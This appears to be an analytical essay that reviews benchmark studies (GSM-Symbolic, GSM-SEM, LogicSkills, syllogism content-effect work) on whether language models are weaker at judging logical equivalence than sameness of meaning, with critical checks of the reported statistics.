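Variants A and B of the toy problem have the same structure, since in both the answer is the total minus the other three numbers, but they are not logically equivalent. A collection with 40 blocks fits the description in A but not the one in B, so one description can be true while the other is false. Changing only a name also breaks the equivalence, because Sophie can own 40 blocks when Maria owns none. Similarly, "if p then q" and "if r then s" share a form without being equivalent.

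A and B are therefore neither logically equivalent nor paraphrases. Because the right answer is no to both questions, pairs like this can't reveal a difference between the two abilities, even if a model sees both problems at once. The models in GSM-Symbolic didn't have to compare problems at all. In one experiment with irrelevant clauses, the prompt included eight solved variants of the same problem, but the model only had to produce a number for a new one.

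A pair of equations makes a better test:

40 + 20 + 15 + b = 175

b = 175 − (40 + 20 + 15)

A person can see that these say the same thing about b without working out that b is 100. A calculator can produce 100 for variant A and 120 for variant B without comparing anything. (The equations are necessarily equivalent but not, on the strict definition, logically equivalent, because an interpretation is free to change the meaning of "+".)

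Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. That covers working out which operations a problem needs and doing them in the right order. The "logical equivalency" that Utting and colleagues write about is much narrower, and Mirzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have tested equivalence. The premise that models are better with meaning than with logic is also a comparison, and GSM-Symbolic has no test of semantic equivalence to compare with its maths scores.

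A model whose answer depends on whether the toys belong to Sophie or Maria isn't responding to the structure of the problem alone. If it can't set content aside, it might well have trouble recognising logical equivalence too, since that depends only on form. This is a reasonable worry about small models whose answers change with the names, but it is hard to apply to GPT-4o, whose average hardly moved when both the names and the numbers changed.

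### Irrelevant clauses

GPT-4o's large drop in accuracy, from 94.9% to 63.1%, was on the problems with an irrelevant clause. Ivanova and colleagues, who doubted most of the other results, found that every model did significantly worse on these problems. If any result in GSM-Symbolic supports the strength premise, this one should.

This is arguably a failure of logic. In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. If the facts about Friday, Saturday and Sunday entail that Oliver has 190 kiwis, they still do when the problem adds that five were small, so a solver that changes its answer has broken this rule.

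But the rule applies only after the solver has worked out what the sentences mean, and the printed solutions go wrong before then. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B wrote that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average and subtracted them. They then correctly added 44, 58 and 83 to get 185. Their mistake was to assume that small kiwis don't count, and 185 is the right answer given that premise.

Another problem asks what Liam should pay "now" for some school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291. o1-preview took 10% off every price and gave $261.90, the correct total for a year earlier. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe such errors as turning statements into operations "without truly understanding their meaning". By that description, the models' worst failure is one of understanding, which would count against the premise that models are skilled with meaning.

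Some of the failures may not be errors. People don't usually mention small kiwis for no reason, and a reader might suppose that they should be left out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to test this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the new test used 945 generated by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the added clauses truly irrelevant. For example, it kept a clause about four of the boys in a problem being siblings of some of the girls, but removed one about three of a player's baskets later being reclassified as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

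The result suggests that GPT-4o can usually ignore a clause that plainly doesn't matter. But a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have removed the ones that mislead language models, including some that wouldn't mislead people. Claude Opus also sorted the clauses and agreed only modestly with GPT-5.5; one model kept 12% and the other 36%. The drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human readers would have judged better what a careful reader would ignore.

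An experiment in the original paper also counts against ambiguity as the full explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause and a solution showing that it should be ignored. A reader who was only unsure what the questioner wanted would have learnt from these examples to ignore such clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models, so GPT-4o might have responded differently.

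GPT-4o's errors on these problems were therefore probably a mixture of misreadings and defensible guesses about what the question meant. Neither kind of error shows a weakness in logic rather than in meaning. Recognising that a detail makes no difference to a question is also more like judging a paraphrase than writing a formal proof. In the dialogue study, for example, a judge had to decide whether added details changed the speaker's point.

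### Equivalent numbers and new stories

Two later tests keep the answer fixed and change how the problem is stated. In *GSM-Identity*, Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026) replaced numbers in GSM8K with less obvious expressions of the same value. In an invented example, "12 eggs" would become "3 × 4 eggs". This is closer to the strength premise than GSM-Symbolic is, because the old and new problems are equivalent, at least mathematically.

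Models trained for maths kept most of their accuracy on the altered problems, while general-purpose models lost a good deal of theirs. Models with around 7 billion parameters handled the changes about as well as people did, and models with more than 70 billion were more accurate than people and less affected by the changes. Large models therefore had no more difficulty than people with this kind of equivalence. But the models also had to solve the problems, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the expression, miscalculating its value or making an unrelated mistake.

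In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed the story instead, keeping the numbers, calculation and answer the same. They had language models rewrite the problems, so that a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading or a fire breaking out. Two people checked every rewritten problem. If language models were strong on meaning and weak on logic, a new story should reduce their accuracy less than new numbers do.

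Singh and colleagues tested 14 models, counting GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 twice each because they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original GSM8K problems.

| Change to the problem | Average of 14 | GPT-5, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −1.17 | −0.07 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −2.36 | −1.28 |
| New story, same numbers and answer | −4.02 | −2.59 |
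| New names and numbers, then a new story | −8.28 | −7.60 |

A new story hurt performance more than new names and numbers did, the opposite of what the contrast predicts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Singh and colleagues selected for harder rewrites. They gave each rewrite to three other models, including GPT-4o, and if all three solved it, they kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. The 4.02-point drop therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a typical new story.

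Some rewrites also added steps. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11. In another, Priya has $1,100 and ends up with 1% of it as change, so the solver must first work out that 1% is $11. Singh and colleagues list this kind of indirectness among the main causes of failure. They also found that models made errors when problems mixed cents and dollars, or used phrases such as "twice the previous interval", which require the reader to remember earlier quantities. Most of these are problems of reading and keeping track of quantities, and assigning them all to logic or all to meaning would be arbitrary.

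The paraphrase row better fits the premise that models are good with meaning. Models solved reworded problems nearly as well as the originals, so they seem to have recovered the same content from different words. But changing names and numbers lowered scores by only about a point more, even though it also changed the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues also rewrote problems from LogicBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about formal inferences, and scores dropped negligibly. If the models' grasp of logic were especially fragile, scores should have dropped most on these questions.

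One result about training does point towards meaning. *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer GSM8K questions with equations in three forms:

| Form | Example | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | 67.85% |
| Descriptions | eggs laid per day − eggs eaten for breakfast = eggs sold at market | 66.41% |
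| Bare symbols | v0 − v1 − v2 = v3 | 52.46% |

This model scored 14 points higher with descriptions than with bare symbols, so meaningful labels helped it learn the structure of a solution. But it scored slightly higher still with plain numbers and no descriptions. The bare symbols may have been hard because the model had to track what each one stood for. Learning to write equations in a new notation is also a very different task from judging whether two statements are equivalent.

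### Newer models

The scores in GSM-Symbolic come from 2024 models, and language models have since become much better at mathematics. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the original findings no longer hold for the best models. The 2024 models' errors on grade-school problems are therefore poor evidence that language models in general are bad at mathematical reasoning.

Changing the numbers in a problem can still lower accuracy, at least for open models. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) replaced the numbers in word problems, kept the solution steps the same and recalculated the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points for DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, most of the same models' scores stayed near or above 98%, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the problems. Barker and colleagues were also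 looking for changes that would make models fail, so the drops in accuracy don't represent the effect of an arbitrary change.

Progress since 2024 is relevant to the strength premise as a claim about language models in general. It can't explain the dialogue study's result, because that result depended on GPT-4o. Evidence about GPT-4o has to come from its own scores, preferably on tests where it directly judges whether two statements are equivalent.

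## Whether language models are weaker at logic than at meaning

An ideal test of whether language models are weaker at logic than at meaning would have the same model judge logical equivalence and sameness of meaning on matched pairs of sentences. Published tests mostly cover logic. They can still show whether language models are weak at logic and, if so, which models and statements are affected.

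### Formulas and string patterns

In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Karia, Bramblett and colleagues had 17 language models judge whether two formal expressions were equivalent. A program generated the expressions at random. Some were formulas of propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Others were formulas of first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". The rest were regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. In a regular expression, `*` means that the preceding symbol can appear any number of times, including none, so `00*` and `0*0` are equivalent because both match the same strings, those made of one or more zeros.

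The pairs came from a round trip through English:

1. GPT-4o translated an expression into English.
2. Working only from the English, GPT-4o translated it back.
3. An exact checking program decided whether the new expression was equivalent to the original.
4. The model under test compared the two, reasoned in writing and gave its own verdict.

The models coped only with very small expressions. Beyond those, their F1 scores fell sharply, and negation caused errors even in short formulas.

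Part of the fall may occur because F1 drops when equivalent pairs become rarer, even if the judge's skill stays the same. Longer formulas came through the round trip intact less often, so a smaller share of their pairs were equivalent. With more than 20 operators, no model preserved the logic even half the time, except on one simple format that the researchers had used to tune their prompts. If a judge accepts 90% of equivalent pairs and rejects 90% of the others, its F1 is 0.90 when half of the pairs are equivalent but 0.64 when a tenth are.

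The long formulas also have no counterpart in conversation. They could contain 12 different statements, which requires a truth table of 4,096 rows, and few people could compare two such formulas by eye. Karia and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, only as translators, so the results don't show how well such models judge equivalence.

### Choosing an equivalent sentence

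*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* comes closer to paraphrase because its experiments used single sentences. The researchers took 159 sentences from exercises for a logic course and 1,565 from FOLIO, a reasoning dataset, each with a correct formula. They gave a model each sentence with seven shuffled candidates and told it to rank them by how close they were in meaning to the sentence. The candidates were the correct formula, an equivalent rewrite, three versions with one wrong edit, and two forms of the negation.

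The table shows four candidates for "Tom likes every cat that is red". The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is".

| Candidate | Formula | Rough English |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | ∀x((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x)) | For any x, if x is a cat and x is red, then Tom likes x. |
| Equivalent | ∀x(¬(cat(x) ∧ red(x)) ∨ like(Tom, x)) | For any x, either x is not a red cat or Tom likes x. |
| One wrong edit | ∀x((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) ∧ like(Tom, x)) | Everything is a red cat that Tom likes. |
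| Negation | ∃x(cat(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ ¬like(Tom, x)) | There is a red cat that Tom doesn't like. |

A model succeeded if it ranked the correct formula and its equivalent in the top two places, in either order. A random ranking would succeed one time in 21. In another version, a program first translated all the candidates into stilted English. In an easier task, the model only had to pick the correct candidate from up to nine, with no equivalent rewrite among them.

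The table gives success rates in percent, first for the logic course and then for FOLIO. The last column is for a Qwen embedding model, which ranked the candidates by the similarity of their vectors.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct English sentence | 89, 91 | 99, 95 | 75, 82 |
| Correct and equivalent sentences in the top two | 50, 52 | 93, 91 | 30, 42 |
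| Correct and equivalent formulas in the top two | 57, 64 | 98, 94 | 31, 41 |
| Write a formula equivalent to the reference | 84, 73 | 94, 80 | not tested |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are probably the best evidence that language models are weaker at logic than at meaning. The model found the plain statement of a sentence's meaning about nine times in ten, but ranked a logically equivalent version beside it only about half the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the ranking task required two correct choices instead of one. The instructions also mentioned similarity, and a sentence with one wrong word can seem more similar to the original than a correct but convoluted rewrite.

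But o3-mini had the same instructions and succeeded more than 90% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini's trouble doesn't affect all language models. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason at length before answering. The researchers prompted every model to think step by step, but the answer had to be a list of numbers, which may have left GPT-4o-mini little room for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini also did better with formulas than with English sentences, which is unexpected if its strength is supposed to be meaning, although the English was clumsy.

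The FOLIO scores for writing formulas are probably too low. The researchers examined 302 sentences on which both OpenAI models were consistently marked wrong, and found that the error was in the reference formula for 93 of them.

### Validity and counterexamples

Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other. A single countermodel, an interpretation in which one is true and the other false, is enough to show that they aren't equivalent.

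*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested both abilities separately. In 600 of its 1,500 problems, a model had to decide which of six conclusions followed from some premises. In another 300, it had to build a countermodel to an invalid argument, meaning a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. For example, "all F are G, a is G, so a is F" is invalid, and a countermodel needs only two objects, 0 and 1, where both are G, only 0 is F, and a is 1.

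GPT-4o scored 87% on judging validity and 10% on constructing countermodels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96% and 13%. Rabern and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models rely on surface patterns instead of applying rules. They may be right, but constructing a countermodel requires a search and an exactly specified answer, whereas judging equivalence only requires a verdict. Of the wrong countermodels, 72.7% were well formed but didn't refute the argument, so formatting doesn't explain most of the failures. Still, the high validity scores are more relevant to the premise that models are weaker at logic than at meaning.

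The researchers also wrote half of the validity problems in nonsense words. For example, "A human chased a donkey that chased it" became "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". If models could follow an argument only through familiar meanings, they should have scored lower on the nonsense problems, but they averaged 81.1% in English and 82.8% in nonsense. However, prior beliefs would have been little help with the English problems, because people have no firm beliefs about which humans chase which donkeys. The result shows that models can judge validity without familiar content, but it doesn't show whether believable content can mislead them.

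One model, Qwen3-32B, did well on every task, scoring 97% on validity, 89% on countermodels and 85% on translating sentences into formulas. It wrote about 7.5 times as much reasoning as the other models. Rabern and colleagues note the correlation between longer reasoning and higher scores, though Qwen3-32B also differs from the others in its training.

Logic may not be a single ability in these models. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on 200,000 translation and countermodel problems, its translation score rose by 84.0 points and its countermodel score by 25.6, but its validity score fell by 5.7. A person who learned to translate arguments and find countermodels to invalid ones would presumably also get better at recognising valid ones.

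### Equivalent premises, different answers

Reasoning models can still make mistakes when someone rewrites the premises of an argument. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built problems in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* that each had facts, rules and a statement to evaluate. They then rewrote the rules using De Morgan's laws, double negation or material implication, which replaces "if p then q" with "not p, or q". For example, "If Carlos is good at soccer, he will join the club" would become something like "Carlos isn't good at soccer, or he will join the club". The facts, the statement and the right answer stayed the same.

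The researchers tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on the original problems and on a set that combined the three kinds of rewriting. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower on the combined set. Depending on the model, 21.1% to 37.5% of answers changed, about 20 points more than when the same model answered the original problems twice.

Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's score on the mixed set rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

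Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence, and argue against the simpler explanation that the rewritten problems are harder. They reason that if difficulty were responsible, most changed answers would go from right to wrong. But when they compared o3's answers on the mixed set and on the set rewritten by material implication, 12.5% changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right.

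This argument doesn't work, because both of those sets are rewritten. For any two versions of a test,

(right to wrong) − (wrong to right) = drop in accuracy

so two equally hard versions will always produce nearly equal changes, whatever causes the errors. Between the original problems and the mixed set, where accuracy fell by up to 20 points, the changes must have been lopsided. The researchers also point out that Qwen's answers differed between rewritten sets far more often (18% to 19%) than between repeated runs (2.6%). But they measured the repeated runs on the original problems, and answers to harder problems may vary more.

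The experiment shows that convoluted sentences with "or" and "not" make reasoning less reliable, even in a model like o3. It can't show whether the models failed to see that two rules were equivalent, because they never compared the rules. It also didn't test ordinary paraphrases, which would have shown whether rewording matters less when it keeps the logical form. People would probably also find "Carlos isn't good at soccer, or he will join the club" harder to use than the original.

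### A misplaced "or" in a theorem

In formal mathematics, a small logical error can change what a theorem means. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), language models judged whether formal versions of mathematical problems were faithful to the originals. One problem is to show that nine non-equilateral triangles have a perimeter of 60 and whole-number sides a, b and c in arithmetic sequence.

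A formal version written by GPT-4.1 contained the first condition below where the second belonged:

¬(a = b ∨ b = c ∨ a = c)

¬(a = b ∧ b = c ∧ a = c)

The first condition rules out any triangle with two equal sides, while the second rules out only equilateral triangles. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, described the faulty condition as "non-equilateral" and accepted the formal version as preserving the problem's logic, but a human expert rejected that version.

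GPT-4.1 clearly misread the condition, but its verdict on the whole statement is defensible. The formal version separately requires that a < b < c, so no two sides can be equal. The two conditions differ on their own, but the full statement describes the same nine triangles with either one, from (19, 20, 21) to (11, 20, 29).

In the same explanation, GPT-4.1 made a worse mistake that Zhang and colleagues don't mention. It called the triangle inequalities (each pair of sides must add up to more than the third) redundant, but without them, lengths of 5, 20 and 35 would count as the sides of a triangle.

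Experts don't always agree about such cases either. Zhang and colleagues had two experts rank three formal versions of each of 100 problems, and the two agreed on about 70% of pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.4 agreed with each expert on between 60% and 75% when it judged specific properties separately and a theorem prover checked the syntax. So it agreed with the experts roughly as often as they agreed with each other, although these are rankings of quality and don't give an error rate for equivalence.

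### Twenty false alarms from an accurate judge

In database testing, an accurate judge of equivalence can still be nearly useless. Testers write two queries that should return the same rows and run both. If the results differ, either the database has a bug or the queries weren't equivalent. In *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, Mang, He and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write such pairs and normally accepted only those that a prover could show to be equivalent.

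In one experiment, GPT-5 replaced the prover, and the system ran until it had reported 20 bugs. All 20 reports were false. But a check of 20 pairs that GPT-5 had accepted found that 19 were equivalent.

The two results are compatible because real bugs are so rare in mature databases. Let e be the share of accepted pairs that aren't equivalent, b the chance that a test with an equivalent pair exposes a real bug, and d the chance that a test with a non-equivalent pair returns different rows. The share of reports that are real is

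(1 − e)b / ((1 − e)b + ed)

Suppose e is 5%, as in the check of 20 pairs, and testers run 100,000 tests. About 95,000 use equivalent pairs. Mang and colleagues say that it often takes thousands of queries to find one bug. If b is 1 in 5,000, those tests give 19 real reports. The other 5,000 tests use faulty pairs. If one in ten of those (a made-up figure) returns different rows, they produce 500 false reports. Only 19 of the 519 reports, or 3.7%, would be real. If reports were independent, 20 in a row would all be false almost half the time. For half of the reports to be real, GPT-5 would have to wrongly accept only about one pair in 500.

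The 20 false alarms are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5's grasp of logic. Its error rate among accepted pairs is also uncertain, since one error in 20 gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. It was less reliable when it rejected pairs, as five of ten rejected pairs were in fact equivalent. Eight of the prover's ten rejections were mistaken, but all the accepted pairs that the researchers checked were correct.

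In one of its errors, GPT-5 judged that a query for every row was equivalent to a query for rows in which "c ≥ c or c < c". That condition is always true in ordinary logic and arithmetic. But in SQL, the language of database queries, a cell can hold the marker NULL instead of a value. A comparison with NULL is neither true nor false, so the second query leaves out rows where c is NULL. GPT-5's answer would have been right under the usual rules of logic, but it overlooked this special rule of SQL.

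### Believable conclusions

Even when a language model can follow logical form, its judgement of whether an argument is valid may shift with how believable the statements are. This is called a content effect, and people show it too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several language models, including GPT-3.5, on three tasks.

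The simplest task is the closest to judging equivalence. People and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second follows logically but is false. Both people and models were highly accurate, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy.

Content mattered much more with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid if they believed its conclusion. The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over D and 7, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. Choosing 7 depends on the contrapositive, "if not 3, then not D". Most people find the right cards more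 easily when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol. Several of the models also did significantly better with realistic rules, and they were generally more accurate than the human participants.

So the models and people had much the same weakness in abstract logic. Content effects also grew as the inferences got harder in these experiments. A short rewording of a telephone remark is more like the puddles problem than the card problem.

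Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured how far written reasoning reduces the effect. They built 1,280 syllogisms that varied in both validity and plausibility. One valid argument with an implausible conclusion is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." An invalid argument with a plausible conclusion is "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines."

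If A is a model's accuracy on a group of syllogisms, the content effect is

CE = ½[A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility completely determines the answers. The first four rows of the table give accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
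|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

When answering directly, both models rejected about four in ten valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Writing out their reasoning removed most of those errors. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in size or training can't explain the improvement.

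Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and subtracted one average from the other to get a validity vector. They used the same procedure with true and false statements to get a plausibility vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64, whereas the validity vector had little similarity to vectors for two unrelated distinctions. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector could reverse a model's answer about whether an argument was valid.

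The similarity was about as high when the models reasoned in writing, so reasoning seems to compensate for the overlap without removing it. The researchers also reduced the content effect directly by adding a vector for the difference between the two tasks. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7% without written reasoning. They chose the layer and strength that worked best, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. But such a simple intervention could hardly have taught the model logic, so the model must already have been able to distinguish valid arguments, with plausibility interfering. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites another study with a similar conclusion, that models learn content-independent reasoning mechanisms which are entangled with world knowledge.

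The size of the effect now varies widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on syllogisms where logic agrees with intuition with accuracy on those where it doesn't.

| Model | Logic agrees with intuition | Logic conflicts with intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
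| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |

Of the 14 models tested, 12 did better when logic and intuition agreed than when they didn't. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points, though for the best models it was about a point. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't always prevent a large gap, since Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking is a reasoning model and had a gap of 28 points.

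Researchers still treat the influence of believability on models' logical judgments as an unsolved problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a shared competition divided each entry's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect, a measure of how much accuracy depended on believability. An entry that relied on believability therefore lost marks even if most of its answers were right.

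### Familiar names and bare symbols

The premise that language models are weaker at logic than at meaning resembles the title thesis of Tang, Zheng and colleagues' (2023) *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. They gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT facts about an invented family and rules for working out relationships, such as that a person's mother's sister is their aunt. The models had to classify further statements about the family as true or false. In another version, symbols such as "r1" and "r2" replaced relationship words such as "sister" and "mother", so only the rules gave the symbols any meaning.

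The table shows accuracy in percent, with worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Familiar names, no rules | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Misleading names (such as "sister" for "mother") | 48.9 | 73.4 |
| Symbols | 53.7 | 67.6 |

GPT-4 scored 22 points higher with familiar names than with symbols. But with the familiar names, it did just as well when the researchers removed the rules, because it already knew what an aunt was. It could therefore solve much of the problem from what it knew, whereas with symbols it had to find and apply rules among dozens of facts. The gap shows that GPT-4 was better at using what it knew than at following unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't show that the model needed meaning to reason at all.

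The misleading names are a better test, since background knowledge would give wrong answers. Tang and colleagues write that models did even worse with these names than with symbols. That holds for ChatGPT, but GPT-4 scored nearly six points higher with the misleading names. Perhaps ordinary words are easier for GPT-4 to keep track of, even when they have the wrong meanings.

Familiar words no longer helped when common sense was irrelevant. Tang and colleagues also used problems about whether, for example, a cow likes a squirrel under arbitrary rules about animals. On one-step problems, ChatGPT answered 69.0% correctly with the animals' names and 69.1% with symbols. When it reasoned step by step, it did worse with the names than with symbols. This fits the later result with borogoves and toves, that replacing meaningful words with meaningless ones does little harm if the meaningful words offered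 no help.

In the fine-tuning experiment in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, descriptive names also beat bare symbols, by 14 points, when the model wrote the final answer itself. When a program calculated the answer from the model's equations, which tests whether the equations were right, descriptive names scored 60.5% and bare symbols 58.9%. The model had learned the structure of the solutions almost as well from symbols as from descriptive names, and most of the 14-point gap came from the final answers it wrote.

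On the altered problems, the gap between names and symbols was larger even with the program's help (64.0% against 57.8%), so meaningful names may have helped the model a little with structure. On both sets, scores were highest for equations with plain numbers and no description of what the numbers count.

Even if language models were semantic reasoners, it wouldn't follow that they are better at meaning than at logic. Using knowledge about aunts to answer a question about a family is different from recognising that two sentences say the same thing. Knowledge can even make paraphrases harder to judge, because a reader may treat a likely consequence of a sentence as part of its meaning.

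### Which version of the premise survives

These results are hard to reconcile with a general weakness at logical equivalence. o3-mini usually recognised equivalent sentences and formulas, GPT-5 was right about 19 of the 20 database queries that it accepted, and several models judged both believable and unbelievable syllogisms almost perfectly.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that language models are weaker at logic when they answer without first reasoning in writing. The Qwen models that rejected many valid but implausible arguments accepted most of them after writing out their reasoning. This weakness could also have affected the dialogue study, where GPT-4o had to answer yes or no. But there is little evidence of it in GPT-4o, which judged validity well in *LogicSkills*. The half-right rankings of equivalent sentences came from the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

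Language models still have some difficulty with logic when they write out their reasoning. In tests from 2024 to 2026, models had trouble with negation and with "or" in place of "if", and o3 was among those that made mistakes on rewritten premises. The most defensible version of the question's premise is therefore the narrow claim that some language models, especially when they answer directly, have trouble with certain logical forms and with arguments whose conclusions conflict with common knowledge.

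GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes about meaning. It wrongly separated a fifth of the pairs of short answers that a person had judged to mean the same. Without matched tests of both abilities, we can't tell whether GPT-4o is better at meaning than at logic, or by how much.

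## Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Even if GPT-4o is better at meaning than at logic, that skill may not explain its 13-point lead on the 400 dialogue items. GPT-4o was far larger than the classifiers, and its question matched what the annotators wanted. The classifiers' rule may also have been too strict. GPT-4o had written the sentences it judged, the sample may have been unbalanced, and the annotators may have seen GPT-4o's verdicts before giving their own.

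### The case for skill with meaning

In the dialogue study's example, a boss confirmed "that we were absolutely crazy". Utting and colleagues accept "we were wildly off the mark" as one alternative. People can be off the mark without being crazy, so the alternative doesn't entail the original. To accept it, a judge has to decide that the softer wording hardly changes the speaker's point.

A test of whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another does not allow for that decision. GPT-4o can be prompted to make it directly, and has presumably learned from its training text what people usually count as a paraphrase. This pair is the strongest case for the premise that skill with meaning, rather than logic, explains GPT-4o's lead. If the premise is right, the lead should come mostly from pairs like this one, and should shrink when the task is to judge logical equivalence.

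### Entailment classifiers also learn meaning

The argument assumes that the classifiers were doing something other than judging meaning. *Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Nakov, 2023) illustrates disagreement over labels with an MNLI pair whose premise is "Look, there's a legend here" and whose hypothesis is "See, there is a well known hero here". Of 100 people who labelled it, 57 chose entailment, 42 neutral and one contradiction. They presumably disagreed about what "legend" meant, which no rule of logic can settle.

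A classifier trained on such labels learns from people's judgements of meaning. The dialogue study therefore compared two questions about meaning (whether one sentence follows from another, and whether the two say the same thing) rather than comparing skill with meaning to skill with logic.

A defender could reply that entailment is still closer to logic than paraphrase is. If so, language models should do better against small trained models when judging sameness of meaning than when judging entailment. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT, given no worked examples, with BERT-base, a small network fine-tuned for each kind of task. On seven datasets, both systems scored how close two sentences were in meaning, and BERT-base's scores correlated better with human scores on six, including a standard English set (0.868 against ChatGPT's 0.827). BERT-base was also more accurate on all three entailment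 datasets.

ChatGPT therefore showed no special advantage on meaning. On MNLI, the source of the dialogue classifiers' training data, Wang and colleagues cite a result in which ChatGPT scored 89.3% and RoBERTa-large 88.0%, though they warn that ChatGPT may have seen the test pairs in training. These results are from 2023, and correlations can't be compared directly with accuracies. Still, the results don't fit the idea that language models do well on meaning and badly on entailment.

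### Size and training data

Utting and colleagues mention that GPT-4o is "far larger and more powerful" than the classifiers. If that explains its lead, a large model should also do better than a small one when both get the same question.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, compared a DeBERTa classifier with Llama 3 70B for grouping answers by two-way entailment. They were training a small Llama model to say when it didn't know an answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them with one of the two models, and trained the small model to abstain where the answers varied too much in meaning.

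They scored the trained models by their distance from a perfect one. If a model gets C of N questions right and I wrong, and abstains on the rest, then

distance = √((I² + (N − C)²) / 2N²)

A model that answers everything with 70% accuracy scores 0.30, and lower is better.

| Type of answer and test questions | Grouped by DeBERTa | Grouped by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, familiar datasets | 0.411 | 0.364 |
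| Full sentences, new datasets | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| A few words, familiar datasets | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| A few words, new datasets | 0.482 | 0.473 |

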